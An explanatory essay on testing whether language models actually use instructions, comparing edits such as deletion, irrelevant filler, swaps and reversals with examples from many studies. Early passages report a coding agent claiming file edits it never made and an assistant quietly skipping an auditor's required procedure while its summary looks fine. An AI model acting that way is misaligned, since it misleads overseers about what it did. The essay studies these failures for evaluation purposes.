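# Changing an instruction to test whether a model uses it

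## What the test asks and what it compares

A language model's output often fits an instruction in its prompt, but the model may have produced the same output without that instruction. A fairly direct way to test whether the instruction had an effect is to change it, keep the rest of the prompt the same, and run the model again to see whether the output changes as the new wording requires.

Suppose a user asks an assistant how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt and adds "keep it short". The assistant answers in two sentences. If it answers every question in two sentences, the reply would have been just as short without the request, so its length isn't evidence that the request had any effect. Sending more questions with "keep it short" would only produce more short answers. It would be more useful to ask for a long, detailed answer. If the reply grows to a page, requests about length affect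 this assistant. If the reply is still two sentences, the first one was probably short out of habit too.

An assistant's habit does no harm when it happens to match the request. It becomes a problem when the assistant does a different task from the one the user requested and the result looks fine. Sometimes a quick check can catch this. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) describes a coding agent that reports creating one file and correcting three others, but opening the files shows that the new one is empty and the other three are unchanged.

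In other cases, the output looks fine even though the model ignored the instruction. *The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) gives the example of an auditor who tells an assistant to open fifty files one at a time. The assistant agrees, then summarises all fifty with a single batched command. In Shin's experiments, six models ignored the required procedure in all 60 sessions run under default conditions, and nine people who read only the replies failed to identify any of the fifteen sessions in which a model had complied. The paper is a single-author preprint, and the models it tested, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, are now old. It also makes the stronger claim that nobody could ever detect the gap from text, which can be true only where the text carries no trace of the method. Still, an auditor can't tell from a decent summary of fifty files how the assistant read them.

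The same thing happens with requests about how to help. *PersonaChatBench* (2026), which evaluates assistants on simulated users, scores the task and the user's expressed needs separately, and the two scores differ. If a student asks for help learning to solve a maths problem, giving them the right answer completes the task but takes away the chance to learn.

### The comparison

Call the instruction under test the *target instruction*, written I. Everything else the model receives is the *context*, x: the user's question, attached documents, earlier messages, all the other instructions. The *edit* is the change the tester makes to the target instruction, which may mean deleting it, putting something neutral in its place or swapping it for an incompatible demand. Write I′ for the edited version. A model that samples its words can give different outputs to the same prompt, so the things to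 compare are two probability distributions over outputs y:

p(y | x, I) and p(y | x, I′)

When the edit deletes the target instruction, the second distribution is the model's *default*, meaning what it produces from the same context without that instruction. The stain-removal assistant's default is two sentences. y has to include whatever the instruction is about. For the auditor's instruction, that means the log of commands the assistant issued, since quite different procedures could produce identical summaries.

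The two prompts form a *minimal pair*, meaning they differ only in the target instruction. *RealControlBench* (2026), a benchmark for controlling models through their internal representations, pairs a question followed by an instruction, such as "Answer in lowercase", with the same question alone. *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?* (2025) instead swaps one instruction for another. Its prompts contain some facts, an instruction and a format directive (such as to answer in one word), and only the instruction differs within a pair. In one task, the model must give the first or the last letter of a given word, depending on the instruction, so the correct answer changes while the word stays the same.

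If x is not held fixed, a difference in behaviour can't be attributed to the changed instruction alone. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) audits an agent that led people through career-reflection exercises in two studies. Participants in the first study found the agent repetitive, so the trial team rewrote its system prompt (the standing instructions an operator gives a model) before the second. The agent's behaviour could then differ between the studies because of the new prompt or the new participants, so the paper treats the differences as descriptive. Even with the same participants, nobody could have attributed a difference to any one rule, because the rewrite changed many rules at once.

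The comparison gives three quantities. The *compliance rate* is the share of outputs that satisfy the given instruction, for whatever reason. *Sensitivity* is how much the output, or its distribution, changes after the edit, in any direction. *Directed change* is change toward what the edited instruction demands. Suppose the tester replaces "keep it short" with "answer at length", and the assistant switches from a paragraph to a bulleted list of the same forty words. This shows sensitivity but no directed change, because the answer has not become longer. Sensitivity alone is also weak evidence because outputs can change when an instruction is reworded without changing its meaning. The tester needs to know how much they change in that case, which is the paraphrase baseline, before interpreting the effect of an edit.

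The test addresses the *counterfactual* question of what the model would have output if the instruction had been different. Such questions can rarely be tested directly on people, because someone who has read a request can't return to the same situation without having read it, and will remember the first wording if asked again with a different one. Experimenters therefore usually compare groups of people and infer what they can about the average. A model with no memory between sessions starts each run from the same parameters and the same text, so the tester can run it again with I′ in place of I. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trains models to predict how their own behaviour would change under such edits, but concedes that the predictions are of no use in themselves because one could run the counterfactual instead.

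If the model samples its outputs, a rerun can't recover what one particular reply would have been. Repeated runs can only estimate the distribution that reply would have come from. If a commercial assistant keeps memories of past conversations, or its provider updates it between runs, then x changes along with I.

### Satisfying, depending on and understanding an instruction

People who say that a model "followed" an instruction may mean that the output satisfies it, that the output depends on it, or that the model understands it. Checking the first claim requires only one output and a way to tell whether it satisfies the instruction. The test directly addresses only the second claim, by comparing p(y | x, I) with p(y | x, I′), the output distributions under the original and changed instructions.

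A model can satisfy an instruction while depending very little on it, as Farajidizaji and Raina (2026) show in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*. They gave Qwen3.5 models, ranging from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, the same multiple-choice questions under two instructions: pick the correct option, or pick an incorrect one. Only the second instruction distinguishes a model that reads the instruction from one that picks the correct option out of habit. On reading-comprehension questions from school exams that each model had answered correctly under the ordinary instruction, the smallest model still chose the correct option 95.72% of the time when told to choose a wrong one, compared with 4.15% for the largest. The smallest model's correct answers under the ordinary instruction had therefore depended very little on what the instruction said. Larger models didn't always do better.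 On one set of arithmetic problems, where the unusual instruction asked for twice the answer, the 27-billion-parameter model gave the plain answer more often than the 9-billion-parameter one.

In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, Webson and Pavlick (2021) gave language models pairs of sentences and had them judge whether the first implied the second. They used more than 30 prompt templates, some sensible, some irrelevant and some misleading. One model, T0++, scored 78% both when the template asked whether the inference was justified and when it asked whether the text was grammatical. All the sentences were grammatical, so a model judging grammar would have answered yes every time and scored 52.7%.

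Yet most models in that study did markedly worse when the two sentences appeared with no added text, so they weren't ignoring the templates. Their performance depended on having a prompt of roughly the right kind but, in many of the comparisons, very little on the instruction it contained. Webson and Pavlick treat a difference in performance between sensible and senseless prompts as necessary for understanding but not sufficient, which seems right. A model that shortened its answers whenever the word "short" appeared anywhere in the prompt would pass a test that simply replaced "short" with "long", but few people would say that it understood the request.

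A model that fails the test may still understand the instruction. Webson and Pavlick point out that a person can understand an instruction perfectly and still perform the same with or without it, because the task is too hard or because they choose to ignore the instruction. *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025) concludes too quickly that a model built to predict people's choices in psychology experiments doesn't truly understand instructions. It bases this on the model still predicting well with the instructions removed or replaced, but the predictions also got significantly worse, which is a sign that the model depends on the instructions.

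### Where the test comes from

The idea of changing one part of an input and observing the output developed largely in research on natural language inference. In that task, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Two groups tried leaving the premise out. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on hypotheses alone, and it labelled about 67% of a standard test set correctly. Always guessing the most common label would have scored 34%. The crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses had left clues. When asked for a contradiction, they tended to use words like "nobody" and "never", or to describe someone as sleeping. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural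 Language Inference*, found that a hypothesis-only classifier did better than guessing the most common label on six of ten datasets.

These *partial-input baselines* correspond to measuring a model's default. If the context alone usually leads to the right output, a high score is weak evidence that the model used the rest. But the baseline is a different model that was never given the premise, so its success doesn't show that a model given both sentences ignores the premise. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested this objection in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. They took examples that a simple model had got right, many of them from the hypothesis alone, and rewrote the premise by hand so that the correct label changed. A model trained on both sentences mostly changed its answer to match. Its accuracy was between 76% and 90% for five of the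 six possible label changes, and 42% for the sixth, from neutral to entailment. The model therefore used the premise much of the time, even though the hypothesis alone was often enough to predict the original label.

A weak baseline doesn't rule out shortcuts either. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) found test examples that a hypothesis-only model got wrong but that became easy once the model also saw the last noun of the premise. The hypothesis-only baseline could not have exposed that shortcut.

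Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, automated the editing. They replaced the premise with one drawn at random from another example, which almost always leaves two unrelated sentences, and counted how often the model changed its answer. As GPT-3 received more worked examples in its prompt, its accuracy rose but it changed its answer less often when the premise was replaced, a problem that accuracy scores alone would not reveal.

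Hand-made edits that change the correct answer became a general method under the name *contrast sets*. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) asked the people who build a dataset to make small changes to its test items, usually ones that change the right answer. In one example, a caption correctly says that two similar chow dogs face each other in a photograph. Changing "dogs" to "cats" while keeping the same photograph makes the caption false. Models did worse on the edited items than on the originals, by up to 25%. In an adversarial example, by contrast, the correct answer stays the same and the attacker looks for a change that fools the model. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that contrast sets have only negative predictive power, because a wrong answer exposes a fault but right answers can't confirm that the model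 would handle edits that weren't tested. *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019) had used similar edits to give the same hypothesis two different labels under two different premises, so that a model that reads only the hypothesis has little information for choosing between them.

The other half of the comparison comes from *Beyond Accuracy*, in which Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) borrowed a software engineering practice of testing how outputs relate to one another when nobody knows the correct output for each input. Their CheckList method includes two such tests. In an *invariance test*, the tester makes a change that shouldn't matter and checks that the output stays the same. In a *directional expectation test*, the tester makes a change that should matter in a known way and checks the output against that expectation. For software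 that rates the sentiment of messages to airlines, swapping one city's name for another shouldn't alter the rating, and adding "You are lame." shouldn't make it more positive. Google's commercial sentiment model failed the first kind of test on 20.8% of cases when the testers switched locations, and the second on 34.6% when they added negative phrases. For an instruction, the swap is the directional test and the rewording is the invariance test. A tester who ran only the swap on a system with failure rates like these could easily mistake a reaction to new words for a response to a new request.

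## Choosing the edit: delete, neutralise or replace the instruction

To test whether "keep it short" affected the answer about red wine, the simplest edit is to delete the instruction. A tester could also replace it with a sentence that asks for nothing, such as "the shop on the corner closes at six", scramble its words, or ask for a full page instead. Only the request for a full page asks for something that a habitually brief assistant wouldn't do anyway.

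### What each edit removes

Deleting an instruction shows what the model does by default. If the answer gets longer without a request for brevity, the request was keeping it short. If the length stays the same, the request made no difference in this case, but the model may still respond to other requests about length. Similarly, someone who habitually writes two-line emails will do so without being asked, but can still write a page on request. Researchers can run the same test on a robot that takes verbal commands by sending it a blank command and checking whether it does its usual task anyway.

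Deleting an instruction also changes the prompt's layout, which can affect performance by itself. Most of the models that Webson and Pavlick tested did worse with no added text. But ALBERT, a small model that fills in a blank anywhere in a text, learned nearly as well from some of these bare prompts as from proper instructions once it had 32 training examples. One of the bare prompts that worked put the blank for the answer between the two input sentences. A drop in performance after deletion may therefore come partly from how the remaining text is arranged.

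Replacing the instruction with irrelevant text removes the demand while keeping something in its place, but neutral text is hard to find. *KCIF* (2024) tested instructions that didn't apply to the question, such as "add one to the answer if it is a number" when the answer was a word. These should have changed nothing, yet the paper reports performance drops of 5–20% in models of every size it tested.

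Text that only resembles an instruction can do the same. In *The Curse of Helpfulness*, Su, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked models to perform a task such as translation on documents containing three stray fragments, like an editor's "(revise this paragraph)" or a leftover "Output as JSON". A model passed an item only if it did the task properly and acted on none of the fragments. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, the pass rate in the Qwen3 family fell from 65.97% for the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) to 37.6% for the largest (235 billion). As filler, the shop's closing time is probably harmless, but "see the notes on format" might not be. It makes sense to try several fillers and distrust a result that appears with only one.

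Scrambling an instruction keeps its words but changes their order. If the scrambled version works as well as the original, the model may be responding to single words, or it may have worked out the original order. Most people can guess what "short it keep" means, so scrambling is more useful for instructions of several sentences, which are harder to put back in order.

Unlike deleting or neutralising an instruction, swapping it gives the model something else to do. A reversal is a swap that keeps the task but asks for the opposite result, such as a wrong answer instead of the right one. A plain negation is less precise. "Don't keep it short" rules out a two-sentence answer but doesn't specify a length, so the tester may not know what would count as following it.

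### Thirty templates for one task

Much of the early evidence on these edits comes from Webson and Pavlick, who compared several of them on natural language inference. They wrote their templates in advance so that they couldn't pick the ones that gave striking results. The instructive templates asked a question such as "Are we justified in saying that" followed by the second sentence of the pair. The misleading templates asked about something else, either fairly close to the task, such as whether the second sentence paraphrased the first, or far from it, such as whether the text was sports news. The irrelevant templates added an unrelated remark, such as "If bonito flakes boil more than a few seconds the stock becomes too strong." The null templates contained only the two sentences.

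The models ranged from ALBERT, with 235 million parameters, to GPT-3, with 175 billion. The others were several sizes of T5, a general text model, and of T0, a version of T5 trained to follow hundreds of written prompts. In the few-shot experiments, each model also received labelled examples, up to 256 for the smaller models and 16 for the largest. Training on these examples updated the parameters of every model except GPT-3, which received them only in its prompt.

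When given examples, no model did significantly better with the instructive templates than with irrelevant ones, such as the remarks about fish stock. Misleading templates affected the models differently. The 11-billion-parameter T5 did significantly worse with both kinds of misleading template than with instructive ones, while T0 of the same size did worse only with the far-fetched kind. GPT-3 did about equally well with all of these templates and lost accuracy only when there was no added text.

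Without examples, most models scored barely above chance, so their results revealed little about how they used the instructions. The T0 models could do the task. Of these, the 3-billion-parameter version performed about the same with instructive and misleading templates, while the 11-billion version did worse with far-fetched misleading templates and with irrelevant remarks. Only T0++, which had trained on more datasets than the others, differed significantly in accuracy between proper instructions and every other category. It still scored 72% with a complaint about Middle English inflections in place of the instruction, and 78% when asked about grammar.

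Webson and Pavlick concluded that instruction-tuned models could be "too robust". Developers train a model on many wordings of a task so that it performs well whichever wording a user chooses. But a model that does the usual task under every wording will also do it when the wording asks for a different task. High accuracy across many prompts doesn't show that a model uses the instruction, because a model that ignores the instruction also gets high accuracy.

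The words the model had to answer with mattered more than the templates. With the same sensible question and 32 examples, ALBERT's median accuracy was 22.2 percentage points higher when "yes" meant that the second sentence followed than when "no" did. T0 often learned faster from an irrelevant or misleading question with yes/no answers than from a sensible question with the answers "cat" and "dog". A tester who changes the task description and the answer words together won't know which change had the effect.

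Webson and Pavlick argued in 2021 that if models read instructions as people do, they should do better with a proper instruction than with a misleading or irrelevant one. This assumed that people would also do better with the proper instruction, which the study hadn't tested.

### The same items given to people

Two years later, the same two researchers and two co-authors tested both people and models in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (Webson, Loo et al., 2023). They lightly edited 22 of the templates and combined them with sentence pairs to make 194 items. They gave these to crowdworkers and to four models: T0++, Flan-T5 (another instruction-tuned version of T5), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each person answered one test item and then four control questions, so that nobody could work out the study's purpose from earlier items. The researchers excluded 93 of the 597 people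 because they had answered too fast to have read properly.

They chose the misleading items by hand so that the instruction and the usual task called for opposite answers. In one item, the first sentence says that a male rabbit is a buck and a female one a doe, and the second says that a female rabbit is a buck. The instruction asks whether the two sentences share a lot of words. The answer is yes, but it would be no if the question were whether the second sentence follows from the first. In the earlier study, the same answer could be right for both the inference task and the misleading one.

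With irrelevant text, people behaved much like the models. Given the complaint about Middle English, they gave the correct inference answer 79% of the time, compared with 83% for T0++ and Flan-T5, 75% for GPT-4 and 67% for GPT-3.5. People varied less than the models across the irrelevant templates. Given two sentences, an irrelevant remark and a choice between "yes" and "no", most people apparently guessed that they should check whether the second sentence was true given the first. In a setting like this, the proper instruction is a *redundant instruction*, meaning that the reader can already infer its content from the context.

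Given misleading instructions, people mostly did what the text asked and so scored badly on inference, while T0++, Flan-T5 and, to a lesser extent, GPT-3.5 tended to keep doing inference. GPT-4 was closer to people overall but inconsistent. When the template asked whether the two texts had the same meaning, people answered that question every time and scored 0% on inference, but GPT-4 and T0++ both scored 100%, as if the instruction had not changed. Flan-T5 and GPT-3.5 scored 60%. Each misleading template had only five items, so the figures for any one template are rough.

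The pattern was much the same among people who answered both inference control questions correctly, so the low scores didn't come from an inability to do inference.

This defeats the part of the 2021 argument that relied on irrelevant text. People can read instructions, yet they also do equally well with a proper instruction and a remark about fish stock, so the same result in a model doesn't show that it can't read them. The part about misleading instructions is now stronger, at least where the model has no examples to learn from. This part rested on the assumption that people would switch tasks, and there is now evidence that they do, on items where the switch was visible in the answer.

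The few-shot evidence is weaker than it looked, even for misleading instructions. In a small pilot, Webson and colleagues gave undergraduates 32 items in a row. After each item, they told some of the students whether their answer was right, always scoring it as an inference answer. A student who had been asked whether one text paraphrased the other soon noticed that the feedback didn't fit and switched to inference. Another student with the same instruction but no feedback kept judging paraphrases. A model that learns the usual task from labelled examples despite a misleading instruction may therefore be behaving reasonably, since the examples are better evidence of what the experimenter wants.

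The question about grammar was a poor choice of replacement for a related reason. All the sentences in the pilot were grammatical, so students who got no feedback kept answering yes and began to doubt the question. One decided that "maybe grammar also encompasses the validity of the statement based on the text". T0++'s 78% under that instruction is still strange, since the model saw one item at a time, but an edit that makes the correct answer always "yes" can lead even careful readers to reinterpret the instruction.

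People may also have defaults. In another pilot, 29 people who had never taken part in language research seemed to follow misleading instructions more closely than a group that included experienced participants. Webson and colleagues treated this result as inconclusive, but someone who has judged hundreds of sentence pairs could plausibly start doing it without reading the question.

### Why a conflicting instruction is the stronger test

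How much a result tells the tester depends on how differently a model that reads the instruction and one that ignores it would behave. If e is the observed result, its weight as evidence is the ratio

p(e | the model reads the instruction) / p(e | the model ignores it)

When the ratio is close to 1, the tester has learned almost nothing.

If the tester replaces the instruction with the complaint about Middle English, a competent reader would still give the correct inference answer about 79% of the time, going by the crowdworkers. A model that ignores instructions and is fairly good at inference might give it 83% of the time, as T0++ did. The ratio of the first rate to the second is about 0.95. If the new instruction instead asks whether the sentences have the same meaning, on items where the correct answer is then the opposite one, a model that ignores the instruction would give the inference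 answer as often as before, but the crowdworkers never gave it. The ratio is then close to zero, even if the true rate for people is slightly above the zero observed on a few items.

When the context suggests the task, deleting the instruction has the same weakness as replacing it with irrelevant text. Deletion works well when the instruction asks for something the model wouldn't do unprompted. If an assistant answers the stain question in rhyme when told to, and in prose when the instruction is missing, the difference shows that the instruction had an effect, without the need for a swap. Deletion is less useful when the instruction asks for what the model would do anyway, which is when people most often wonder whether the model is using the instruction. The argument about Centaur, the model of people's choices in psychology experiments, was partly about how much this kind of edit can show.

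Irrelevant text does lower performance on some tasks. According to Webson and colleagues, earlier researchers found that irrelevant and misleading prompts did poorly on a set of arithmetic problems. So how weak the edit is depends on how easily a model can guess the task from the context. Inference, the task Webson and colleagues chose, may be unusually easy to guess, as they acknowledge.

A swap has a limitation too, because it can't show whether the original instruction had any effect. The assistant may write a page when the tester asks for one, but its answer might have been two sentences even without "keep it short". Only a comparison with deletion can settle that. A tester should delete the instruction to find out whether it is worth keeping in the prompt, and swap it to find out whether the model would respond to a different one. The second question is likely to matter more if an operator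 intends to change the instruction later.

### Reversing the instruction

Jang, Ye and Seo (2022), in *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Prompts?*, gave models "negated prompts", most of which reversed the original instruction. "Generate the correct answer to the following question" became "Generate the incorrect answer", and "an appropriate ending" for a sentence became "an inappropriate ending". They used 300 items from each of nine datasets and tested GPT-3 at sizes from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, along with other models. Larger models did better under the original instruction and worse under the reversed one, and the average of the two scores stayed at about 50%.

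Jang and colleagues describe this as an inverse scaling law and suggest that larger models have more trouble with negation. The figures don't require that. Suppose a model picks the same option under both instructions, and that this option is correct for a share a of the items. Under the reversed instruction, it will score 1 − a, because an option is right under one instruction exactly when it is wrong under the other. The average is

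(a + (1 − a)) / 2 = 1/2

whatever the value of a. As a model gets better at the ordinary task, its score on the reversed one has to fall, even if it pays exactly as little attention to the instruction as a smaller model does. An average near 50% shows that the models hardly distinguished the two instructions. It doesn't show that the larger ones distinguished them less. A model that guesses at random would also average 50%, so the figure means little for a model that can't do the ordinary task.

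The same arithmetic helps to explain why the average score stayed at about 50% when Jang and colleagues trained models on the reversed prompts. Scores on those prompts rose, but scores on the original prompts fell. The models seem to have learned to give wrong answers by default, whichever instruction they received, without learning to tell "correct" from "incorrect". Testing them only on the reversed prompts would have made the problem look solved.

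The instructions weren't too hard. Three 13-year-olds answered 100 items from each of three datasets, half with the original instruction and half with the reversed one. Even with the best method for improving them, the models scored 31.3 percentage points below the children, averaged over the original and reversed instructions. Three children are a small sample, but a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

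### What later models do

Small models still fail to follow reversed instructions, while larger recent ones mostly follow them. Besides the multiple-choice questions, Farajidizaji and Raina asked Qwen3.5 models to label the sentiment of texts from three sets, either correctly or with the opposite label. When asked for the opposite label, the smallest model still gave the true one for 94% to 98% of the texts it had labelled correctly under the ordinary instruction, depending on the set. The largest did so for 2% to 9%. A 2022 study might have led readers to expect the opposite pattern.

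Whether the models in the middle followed the reversed instruction depended heavily on its wording. Farajidizaji and Raina used three wordings, including a simple request for the opposite sentiment and a longer one that told the model to identify the correct label but output the incorrect one. On sentences from financial news, the 9-billion-parameter model gave the true label 57% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 47 percentage points across the wordings. With only three wordings, a spread that large means the model nearly always followed one of them and mostly ignored another. A tester who tried only one wording could have concluded either that the model follows the reversed instruction or that it ignores it.

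Farajidizaji and Raina also turned off step-by-step reasoning in these models and, for sentiment and multiple choice, took the answer from the model's first word. A reversal is harder than the original task under these conditions, because the model has to find the right answer and avoid it in a single step.

Reasoning seems to help a good deal. *Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) collects instructions that go against habits acquired in training. One type gives the model a list of easy questions and tells it to get a certain number wrong, such as five out of ten. On the English items of this type, Qwen3-235B scored 58% in the version that reasons before answering and 22% in the version that doesn't. On the Chinese items, the scores were 95% and 20%. Other models' English scores also varied widely: o3-mini scored 94%, Claude 4 Opus with reasoning 90%, GPT-5 75%, GPT-4.1 31% and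 DeepSeek-V3.1 zero.

These compliance rates have no matching prompt that asks for correct answers throughout. They are still informative because nobody expects a model to get exactly five easy questions wrong by habit. The task requires counting as well as reversing, so a model could understand the instruction and still fail. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and they differ too much to support a general claim about how "current models" respond to a reversed instruction.

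A new instruction can conflict with the text it applies to. In *LLMs can be easily Confused by Instructional Distractions*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2025) told six models to translate, rewrite, proofread or restyle a text that was itself a question or a task. The models had trouble not answering the questions, and none of them, including GPT-4o, resisted every kind of distraction. When the text was a story summary with a question at the end, Llama 3.1 70B failed every item that asked it to rewrite, proofread or restyle the text, and succeeded on 9% of those that asked for a translation. But it correctly translated 92% of the maths problems. At least for that model, an instruction to translate is therefore hard to follow when the text is a question about a story, and much easier when it is a maths problem.

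Larger models in the Qwen family are better at following a reversed instruction. Su and colleagues found that they are also more likely to act on stray fragments that nobody meant as instructions. Both results would follow if larger models were more inclined to act on anything phrased as an instruction. If so, larger models would pass a swap more easily, but testers would find it harder to write neutral filler for them.

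### Editing instructions during training

Researchers can also edit the instructions a model is trained on. In *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, Kung and Peng (2023) trained a 770-million-parameter version of T5 on several hundred tasks, each with a written definition and worked examples. They trained some models with the definitions cut down to a list of the permitted labels, or to nothing where the task was to write free text, and others with no definitions at all. They then tested the models on new tasks, with definitions edited in the same way. The models given the cut-down definitions did almost as well as those given the full ones.

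Kung and Peng also compared the trained model with random guessing from the permitted labels. After training on one example per task, the model got 43% of the classification items right, up from about 13% before training, while random guessing got 42.6%. Most of the early improvement could have come from learning to answer in the right format. With 200 examples per task, the model reached 52%, so it did learn something beyond the format.

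This shows that a model can gain a lot from instruction training without learning much from the instructions. As with partial-input baselines, though, the model that did well without the definitions is separate from the one trained on full definitions, so its success doesn't show whether the latter uses them. The prompts without definitions also still included two worked examples, which may have revealed the task.

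Kung and Peng addressed the other question in a smaller experiment with Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model already trained to follow instructions on other data. They did not train it further, and removed the definitions only at test time. Its accuracy on classification tasks fell from 45.1% to 41.7%. On tasks that required free text, its score for overlap with the reference answers fell further, from 44.4 to 34.8. The classification prompts still listed the possible labels, while the free-text prompts kept nothing from their definitions. The larger drop on free-text tasks is therefore consistent with Alpaca using the definitions, and with the labels partly making up for their removal in classification.

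### Matching the edit to the question

When an instruction asks for something the model already tends to do, a tester should normally try both deleting it and swapping it, with more than one wording for the swap. The other edits are useful for narrower questions. The table uses "keep it short" as the target instruction.

| Edit | What replaces "keep it short" | Question it answers | What an unchanged output may mean |
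|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Nothing | Does this instruction make a difference in this context? | The model ignores it, or reads it and would have done the same anyway |
| Irrelevant text | "The shop on the corner closes at six" | Does the demand matter, or only having some text there? | The model ignores the instruction, or falls back on the obvious task as a person would |
| Scrambled text | "Short it keep" | Does the order of the words matter? | The model ignores the instruction, responds to single words, or has restored the order |
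| Swap for a different demand | "Write a full page" | Does the model follow the instruction when it goes against the default? | The model ignores the instruction, or can't or won't do what the new one asks |
| Negation or reversal | "Don't keep it short" | Does the model notice a small change that turns the demand round? | The model ignores the instruction, misses the changed word, or can't carry out the reversed task |

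## Writing pairs that separate following from ignoring

A tester who swaps an instruction also needs a *diagnostic item*, a test item on which following the instruction leads to a different kind of output than ignoring it. For an assistant that answers everything in two sentences, the stain question is diagnostic with "write a full page" but not with "keep it short", because the answer would be short whether or not the assistant followed the instruction.

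It is easiest to build such items in this order:

1. Run the context without the target instruction to find the default.
2. Choose a demand that departs from the default.
3. Check that a reader could tell the two outputs apart.
4. Write the edited prompt, changing only the target instruction and keeping its length, position and tone.
5. Run the edit in both directions.
6. Add items on which the right response is no change.

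### Finding the default

A model's default behavior depends on the context, so a tester's general impression of its habits may be wrong for a particular question. An assistant that answers cleaning questions in two sentences may write a page about the causes of a war. The tester therefore needs to run each question several times without the instruction and count how many outputs already satisfy it.

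Call that share d. Even a model that follows the instruction every time can raise its compliance rate by only 1 − d. Suppose the demand is "answer in under 100 words" and 14 of 20 default answers are already that short. Then d is about 0.7, and the instruction can raise the compliance rate by at most about 30 percentage points. A demand that none of the 20 answers meets is much better. Its d could still be above zero, since a model that meets the demand 14% of the time by default has about a 5% chance of never meeting it in 20 runs.

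When the output is an answer to a question, the model's default answer may be wrong. *ChEF* (2023), a framework for evaluating models that take images as well as text, allows for this by comparing each model's answers with its own earlier ones. The tester records which option the model picks in a multiple-choice question, then tells it to use different labels for the options, such as surnames instead of letters. The score is the share of new answers that pick the same option as before, using the new label. A model that picks the same wrong option both times, and gives it the right surname the second time, has followed the instruction, although scoring against the correct answer would count this as a failure.

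For *Inverse IFEval*, Zhang and colleagues listed conventions that developers follow when they write training examples, such as giving correct answers, commenting code and setting out advice in lists, and then wrote prompts that go against them. This was a shortcut that avoided measuring each model's default. Experts drafted the first questions, language models generated more, and reviewers checked the results. The benchmark has 1,012 items, half in Chinese and half in English. The table gives English scores for OpenAI's o3 and for the version of Qwen3-235B that answers without reasoning first.

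| Category | Items | Example | o3 | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question correction | 90 | A sum whose right answer is missing from the options | 57% | 35% |
| Intentional textual flaws | 86 | Three sentences containing one, two and three typos | 88% | 36% |
| Code without comments | 198 | A database command with no comments | 83% | 85% |
| Counter-conventional formatting | 82 | Ten pieces of advice with no list or paragraph breaks | 68% | 22% |
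| Deliberately incorrect answers | 186 | Ten easy questions, only five to be answered correctly | 79% | 22% |
| Instructional induction | 154 | A familiar kind of maths problem with an unfamiliar question at the end | 71% | 47% |
| Mid-turn instruction modification | 108 | Several requests, each cancelled by the next | 85% | 59% |
| Counterfactual answering | 108 | A question to answer from a passage that contains a false claim | 82% | 52% |

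Overall, o3 had the highest English score, 75.7%, and this version of Qwen3-235B scored 40.3%.

Some of the published figures are inconsistent. With the category sizes in the table, o3's average would be 77.3%. The published average of 75.7% is correct only if the sizes of the code and formatting categories are swapped. Either those sizes or the two columns of scores were probably swapped by mistake, so relying on either category's scores alone would be unwise. DeepSeek-V3.1's score on the English items that ask for wrong answers is also in doubt. The *Inverse IFEval* preprint gave it as zero. The version published at ICLR 2026 gives 28.7%, but keeps an overall score for the model that is correct only if the category score is zero.

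The shortcut can also fail because a convention in training data may not be a habit of the model under test. If a model seldom comments short scripts anyway, leaving comments out is little evidence that it followed "don't add comments". A tester who borrows the benchmark's items should first run each one without the instruction to see what the model does.

Some items have no target instruction to delete. The question correction items expect the model to notice that the question is faulty, though the prompt never asks it to. One gives the weight of a cup full of water and its weight after two-thirds of the water is gone, and asks for the weight of the empty cup. Claude 4 Opus correctly worked out 75 grams, found only 25, 35, 45 and 55 among the options, and chose 45. That is a bad answer, but the model didn't ignore an instruction, because the prompt had none about reporting faulty questions.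 If anything, it followed the multiple-choice format too closely.

### Telling the outputs apart

Before running anything, the tester should write down what output they expect from each instruction. "Be concise" and "be brief" would produce much the same answers, so no scoring method could separate them. To check a pair, the tester can shuffle a few sample outputs and, without showing which instruction produced each one, ask a colleague to match them to the instructions.

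Yes/no tasks need particular care because two different questions often have the same answer. If 40 of 100 items have the same correct answer under the old and new instructions, a model that is perfect at the old task and ignores the swap will still score 40% on the new one. Webson and colleagues avoided this by choosing items whose correct answers were opposite under the two instructions.

*KCIF* attaches an operation to a multiple-choice question. The model may have to print the correct answer in capitals, spell it backwards, add one to it if it is a number, or sort the wrong options into order. Each combination has a single correct output, so a program can check it without a human or another model as judge. The questions come from five existing datasets, and the paper counts 13 kinds of instruction, although its table defines only 12. The researchers followed each instruction by hand and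 rewrote it until all of them got the same output. They then gave 75 of the prompts to two computer scientists, who produced the same response 93% of the time and were correct on 98.7% and 94.7% of the prompts. A tester with fewer resources could run a similar check with two colleagues and a dozen items.

Every model in *KCIF* did much worse when the instruction included an operation than when it only asked for the letter of the correct option. GPT-4o gave the right letter 81% of the time, and its score fell by an average of 29 percentage points across the types of operation, a relative drop of 36%. The relative drop was 52.5% for Llama 3.1 70B and 90.5% for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. The abstract of the version published at the LREC conference in May 2026 gives 40–50% for large and frontier models, a slightly narrower range than in the results. The models tested are from 2024.

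These drops partly reflect the difficulty of the tasks, as well as ignored instructions. Reversing a long sentence letter by letter is hard, and even the two computer scientists made a few mistakes on such items. The most useful comparison is probably the simplest, in which the model must print the text of the correct option instead of its letter. GPT-4o's score fell by 4 points, GPT-4o mini's by 14 and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5's by 20. A common error was to keep printing the letter. Copying an option is easy, so this error looks much more like a habit overriding an instruction than a failed reversal does.

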